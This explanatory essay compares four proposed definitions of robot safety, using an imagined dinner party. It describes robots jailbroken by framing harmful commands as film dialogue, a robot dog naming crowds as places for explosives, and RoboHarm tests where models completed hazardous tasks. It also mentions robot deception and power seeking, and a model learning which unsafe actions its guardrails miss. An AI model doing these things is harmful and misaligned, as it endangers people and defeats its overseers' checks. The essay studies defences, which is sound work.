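A robot that scalds someone is unsafe under every definition that researchers proposed in 2026, but researchers disagree about whether a robot is unsafe if it makes a rude gesture or films someone in the bath. Suppose a household robot is helping at a dinner party and five things go wrong. It bumps into a guest and bruises them, serves satay with peanut sauce to a guest who is allergic to peanuts, makes a rude gesture at another guest, and sends a stranger a video from the bathroom. Finally, it refuses to carry a pot of boiling soup any further and stands halfway to the table, holding it.

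Four papers lead to different verdicts on that evening. Sinha and colleagues sort risks into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, so the robots need layered, context-aware guardrails. Tsai and colleagues count only physical harm. Kim and colleagues divide safety into action, decision and human-centred safety. None of the papers sorts all five incidents, so some entries below apply a paper's wording to a new case.

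| Incident | Taxonomy of risks (Sinha) | Context-aware safety (Robey) | Open-world safety (Tsai) | Three categories (Kim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruising bump | Contextual hazard, physical | Unsafe | Unsafe | Action safety |
| Peanuts | Contextual hazard, semantic | Unsafe | Unsafe | Decision safety |
| Rude gesture | Misalignment | Causes no injury | Out of scope | Human-centred safety |
| Bathroom video | Adversarial actors | Causes no injury | Out of scope | Human-centred safety, on one reading |
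| Abandoned soup | No category of its own | Unsafe if it could burn someone | Unsafe until the pot is somewhere stable | Decision and action safety |

The taxonomy covers the most kinds of harm, but open-world safety handles the soup example better because it explicitly includes what happens after a robot refuses or gives up. A definition can therefore include many kinds of harm but cover only a short period.

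Tsai and colleagues exclude privacy and social harms unless those harms lead the robot to cause physical harm. If a stalker used the bathroom video to find and attack the guest, the injury would probably still fall outside their definition, because the robot wouldn't have inflicted it. They also don't require protection against unrestricted attacks on the robot, and they assume that a faulty planner can't bypass the safety mechanism.

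### Hazards, misalignment and adversaries

Sinha and colleagues define a contextual hazard as one where safety depends on the wider situation as well as on the robot's physical state. They divide these hazards into physical and semantic ones, but add that no clear line separates the two. Satay served to a guest with a peanut allergy eventually has a physical effect, and judging whether a movement is safe may require knowing what the nearby objects are. They therefore place hazards on a spectrum with two axes: how much the judgement depends on context, and how much time passes between the violation and the harm. A hard bump is at one end because it hurts almost anyone immediately. The satay is near the other end because the same plate is fine for the other guests, and the allergic guest has to eat some before it does any harm.

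Dependence on context determines what the robot has to know, such as who has an allergy. The delay before harm determines how long the robot has to check, and whether it can still undo a mistake by taking the plate back. Sinha and colleagues associate semantic hazards with longer delays, but the two don't always go together. Pouring boiling water over a hand is wrong only because of where the hand is, and it burns at once. This combination is especially difficult because a model large enough to understand the scene may be too slow to prevent the burn. Gas from an unlit ring is dangerous regardless of context but takes longer to cause harm, so a cheap sensor can detect it well before anyone is hurt.

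A robot is misaligned when it violates people's values even though its user means well. Misalignment includes bad reasoning as well as bad actions, so a robot can be misaligned before it moves, for example by working out how to cut a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. It also includes long-term risks such as power seeking (a robot with hard tasks might try to upgrade its own computer), deception (a cleaning robot might sweep rubbish under the rug) and collusion between robots. The studies that Sinha and colleagues cite for deception and collusion involve language models, not household robots.

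Adversarial actors range from a user who tests the robot's limits to someone who turns it into a weapon. Others attack the system, perhaps by editing a warning sign out of its camera images or planting a trigger phrase in its training data. Privacy violations are also put in this group, which makes sense when a hacker steals the robot's bathroom video but less sense when the robot uploads the video because nobody changed a default setting.

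These groups classify hazards by cause, and the same outcome can result from any of the causes. The robot might serve the satay because it had no information about the allergy (a contextual hazard), or because it had the information but prioritised finishing the menu (misalignment). Or someone who wanted to hurt the guest might have told it that the sauce contained no peanuts. In all three cases, the constraint is that the robot must not serve this guest peanuts. The defence is an allergy record in the first case, better training in the second, and a check on who may edit the record in the third. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for finding ways a constraint could fail than for writing the constraint.

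### Why a chatbot's refusals may not protect the guests

George Pappas, the senior author of the *Science Robotics* article, argues in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), published by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, that a robot has to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room. For example, a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and Pappas disputes the idea that a robot built on such a model will inherit the habit.

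Barez, a co-author of *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), calls chatbot safety absolute, because a model shouldn't provide a bomb recipe no matter who asks. But a robot's safety depends on context, because when a robot pours from a kettle, the tilt of the kettle, the flow of water and the path of the arm can be identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child.

"Absolute" is too strong a word for chatbot safety, because a chatbot should answer a question about lethal doses differently for a nurse planning medication and for someone in despair. A chatbot gets this context mainly from the conversation, whereas a robot also has to get it from cameras and other sensors, so a filter trained on harmful requests can miss a harm that isn't evident from the request.

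People can also disguise harmful requests. Barez and colleagues found that robots rejected plainly malicious commands such as "hit that person" but accepted hazardous ones that the researchers presented as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test that partly supports the argument about context. In RoboHarm, published in September 2026, three models each controlled a pair of real robot arms and received each of five hazardous instructions 20 times. One instruction was to pour the contents of two containers into the same cup, and only the labels, bleach and ammonia, showed the danger.

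| Model | Safety refusals, of 100 | Hazardous tasks completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 |

Fable refused 20 requests, all of them to stab a baby doll. It refused none of the other 80, which involved chemicals, a heated can of compressed air, a toaster and a power bank in water. MolmoAct2 had no way to refuse in words, and much of its low completion rate came from clumsiness.

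Fable's results are consistent with refusal depending on violent wording, but the doll scene also involved a different kind of harm from the others, and the researchers used only one wording per task. A better test would give each instruction twice, once naming the danger and once leaving the model to infer it from the scene. The surviving records also don't fully establish what was in the containers or whether the appliances had power, so the results are evidence of what the models would attempt, but not of how much damage they would have done.

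GRASP Lab says the researchers recommend three defences: explicit rules in the model's prompt, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data about safe and unsafe actions. Barez also wants protection that works when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake.

A fixed zone is easy to check, but it doesn't account for context, so it would stop the robot from handing over a mug or helping a guest out of a chair. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) reports a similar drawback in two case studies of vision-language models that generated forceful robot motion. The safeguards reduced harmful contact with human bodies, but they also reduced helpful contact. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, an essay that surveys the field, gives the extreme example of chest compressions, which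 may break ribs during resuscitation. The same force on a healthy person is an assault, so no force limit can separate the two cases.

Zones that depend on the scene are a compromise. CORE, a system by Ravichandran and colleagues, turns camera images into forbidden areas, so it can keep a robot away from a wet floor without banning every floor. But a rule about which guest may eat the satay can't be written as an area on a map.

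### Overlaps between the three categories

Kim and colleagues describe decision safety both as complementary to action safety and as a generalisation of it, but these are different claims. If the two are complementary, a plan to serve the soup must pass one check on whether serving it makes sense and another on whether the arm will keep a safe distance. If decision safety is the broader category, an appropriate action is by definition also physically safe, and a designer might drop the second check as redundant.

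Their own guardrail design is consistent with treating the definitions as complementary, since it keeps checking the robot's movements after approving the plan. Constraints should likewise cover both the plan and the movements, because a sensible plan can still go wrong when a guest pushes back a chair.

The categories also don't determine what form a constraint should take. Kim and colleagues classify pouring coffee too fast as a decision safety problem, yet a low-level controller could enforce the limit on flow rate. The category gives the reason for the constraint, but the designer still has to choose what to measure and which component checks it.

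Kim and colleagues define human-centred safety in two ways. In their abstract, it is conformity to human intent, norms and expectations. Elsewhere, they define it by how people perceive the robot. A robot that secretly films a guest in the bathroom can fail the first definition but meet the second, because the guest may still trust it. If the host asked for the video, the first definition's requirements also conflict, because following the host's intent would violate norms.

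A single test for "human-centred safety" probably covers only part of it. Predictability is also an incomplete goal. Rachman and colleagues write that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour to use it, but a robot that predictably puts peanut sauce on every plate could still harm someone with a peanut allergy.

*Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* adopts the same three categories and lists predictability under both decision safety and human-centred safety. The overlap does little harm if designers use the categories as a checklist, but if separate teams are responsible for those two categories, each may assume that the other is testing for predictability.

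### A monitor and two gates

Kim and colleagues argue that foundation-model robots need a guardrail that is separate from the main model and that no command can bypass. In their view, verification before deployment, single all-purpose controllers and end-to-end learned policies are not enough when tasks and environments are open-ended, dangerous cases are rare and people's expectations change. Developers can retrain a model after an accident, but retraining doesn't prevent harm while the robot is carrying out a task. A model that checks its own plan may also approve it because of the same error that produced it.

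Their guardrail has a *monitoring layer*, which estimates risk, and an *intervention layer*, which acts on the estimate.

1. The monitoring layer compares the main model's output with other evidence. It could use an extra sensor to check where the guests are, a second language model to compare the menu with their allergies, and a conventional program to predict whether the arm will come too close to anyone.
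2. The *decision gate* screens the plan before the robot moves. It blocks the satay for the allergic guest, and the robot plans again or asks the host what to serve.
3. The *action gate* checks motor commands while the robot moves. If a guest leans back into the path of the arm, the gate changes the movement, even though the plan was acceptable.

The form of the monitor's output also affects what the action gate can do. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot has an uncertain estimate of an object's position. With only a single confidence score, the gate could do little except stop or continue. Kim and colleagues have the monitor output the uncertainty as an ellipsoid, so the gate can add 8 cm of clearance in the direction where the estimate is poor and 2 cm where it is good. Suppose a gripper 10 cm wide has to pass through a 20 cm gap. With 8 cm of clearance on each side it would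 need 26 cm and have to stop, but if the estimate is good across the gap, it needs only 2 cm on each side, or 14 cm in total.

Caution also has to be divided among the gates because their false stops add up. If three checks each wrongly and independently stopped 5% of safe tasks, together they would stop about 14%. Kim and colleagues would let the decision gate approve a plan on the condition that the action gate can maintain the required distances, and reject it only if the action gate can't.

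### Are separate guardrails necessary?

Kim and colleagues use three examples to argue that safety inside the model can't address some failures alone. The examples are the hot pan and the child, the warehouse robot, and a robot arm that must pick up a red cup beside a glass vase but can't reliably identify the cup. All three begin with mistakes that a foundation model could plausibly make. But each compares a crude guardrail with a better one, and none includes a model that has learned, for example, to slow down and put the pan somewhere else.

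Kim and colleagues' three hypothetical examples show how a separate guardrail could help, but they can't show that it is necessary because they can't rule out every other way of making the robot safe enough.

Experiments offer some support for each side. Safety Chip, the separate checker based on temporal logic, enforced rules that a planner often broke when they were only in its prompt. This is good evidence against relying on prompts, provided someone has written the right rules. In HazardArena's real-robot tests, refusal training inside the policy nearly eliminated unsafe completions without a separate guardrail, but the policy had been trained to refuse those hazards. The necessity claim is about hazards that nobody anticipated, which neither experiment tests.

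Tsai and colleagues don't require any particular architecture. They accept that more capable models, better safety data and formal limits could all contribute, and that a manufacturer could narrow the robot's permitted uses. For example, a robot that isn't allowed to carry hot liquids doesn't need a gate for boiling soup, but it does need to recognise boiling soup reliably.

*Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* favours enforcement outside the model, but says the case for it would weaken if safety trained into the policy held up in the field, both in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a robot the best available internal training, adding a guardrail to one, and counting injuries and needless refusals when both face hazards that neither development team had seen. Until someone does this, the claim that external enforcement is necessary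 remains an engineering judgement, though a reasonable one for models that behave as Astra and Fable did in RoboHarm.

### Shared blind spots and mismatched layers

A guardrail that uses a foundation model may make the same mistakes as the robot it supervises. Kim and colleagues want the two to share no parameters or training objectives, and as little training data as possible, but concede this is hard to ensure. Even models from different companies can learn from much the same data.

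A monitor can miss far more unsafe plans when its errors are correlated with the planner's. Suppose a planner proposes something unsafe in 5% of risky situations, and a monitor misses 5% of unsafe plans in a general test. If their errors are independent, an unsafe plan gets through in 0.25% of risky situations. But if the monitor misses 60% of this particular planner's unsafe plans, the figure is 3%, or 12 times as high. The general test wouldn't reveal this, so testers have to measure how often the monitor catches the planner's actual mistakes.

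Kim and colleagues reply that independence comes in degrees, and they call for ways to measure it. A designer can also use checks that involve no foundation model, such as a heat sensor, whose reading isn't affected by a language model's mistake about a mug. But such checks are harder to find for the satay, and separate models may depend on the same sensors. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk before serving it, and adding a second language model wouldn't fix this.

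Sinha and colleagues also warn that separate layers with different representations or timing can together produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. For instance, the decision gate might approve satay for the chair on the left, where a guest without allergies is sitting. If that guest then swaps seats with the allergic guest, the action gate still delivers the plate smoothly to the left-hand chair, and the allergic guest eats it. Both gates worked as designed, but the approval depended on who was in the chair, and the action gate tracked only the chair's position.

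The proposed remedy is to design the layers together, so that they use compatible representations and the action gate stays conservative until the slower decision gate finishes. In this case, the approval would have to name the guest instead of the chair. However, the more the layers share, the more easily one error can affect them all. Tsai and colleagues describe a planner, monitor and controller that all work as designed but rely on the same outdated picture of the room.

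Kim and colleagues also suggest that the main model could learn to stop proposing actions that the gates would reject. The robot would then hesitate less, but the model might instead learn which unsafe actions the gates don't block. Developers could guard against this by using some checks only for testing.

Another objection is that the guardrail seems to require a second foundation model, with the same weaknesses that justified adding a guardrail. Sinha and colleagues write that guardrails for generalist robots may themselves have to be "safety generalists", with knowledge as broad as the robot's range of tasks. Defenders can answer that checking is often easier than doing, since a monitor can detect that satay contains peanuts without being able to cook it.

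### What a wider definition costs

Wider definitions of safety are harder to test. An inspector can check for a collision with a force gauge and a log of distances. To check whether a robot served peanuts to someone with an allergy, the inspector also needs a record of ingredients, allergies and who was sitting where. Whether a gesture is rude depends on who sees it, and *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* notes that sensors can't perceive consent or intent. Images from a bathroom camera used with permission for a medical reason could look exactly like images that violate someone's privacy.

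A wider definition of safety also requires more trials. To claim with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure. Testing all five kinds of incident separately takes 1,495 trials. Much of the scoring for collisions can be automated, but people would have to judge the gestures, and they may disagree.

Combining the results into one safety score would be misleading. If every failure counted equally, a robot that made 20 rude gestures would score worse than one that burned five people. Sinha and colleagues therefore want measures that separate failures by severity. Someone still has to decide how severe an insult or a leaked video is, and a person filmed while bathing may consider the leak worse than a bruise.

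Responsibility also becomes less clear. If the robot exceeded a published speed limit when it bumped the guest, investigators can look for the faulty part and its maker. Serving the satay might be the fault of the host who forgot to enter the allergy, the firm that trained the planner, or the company that combined planner and robot into a product. Barez writes that existing liability and consumer laws are untested in such cases, and expects companies to favour speed over caution until regulators assign liability. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* adds that product liability law assumes a standard of care that someone can specify, which a requirement like "the robot should respect social norms" doesn't provide.

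These are good reasons to certify robots against narrow requirements, but they don't justify ignoring the other harms. The guest in the video was harmed whether or not a certificate covers that kind of harm. Some privacy rules are also easy to check once they are specific, such as "the camera stays off in the bathroom unless the person there turns it on". A manufacturer could publish its hazard log with a row for every such harm, including who is responsible for a failure. The row for the rude gesture might stay almost empty for years, but a buyer could see that nobody had tested for it.
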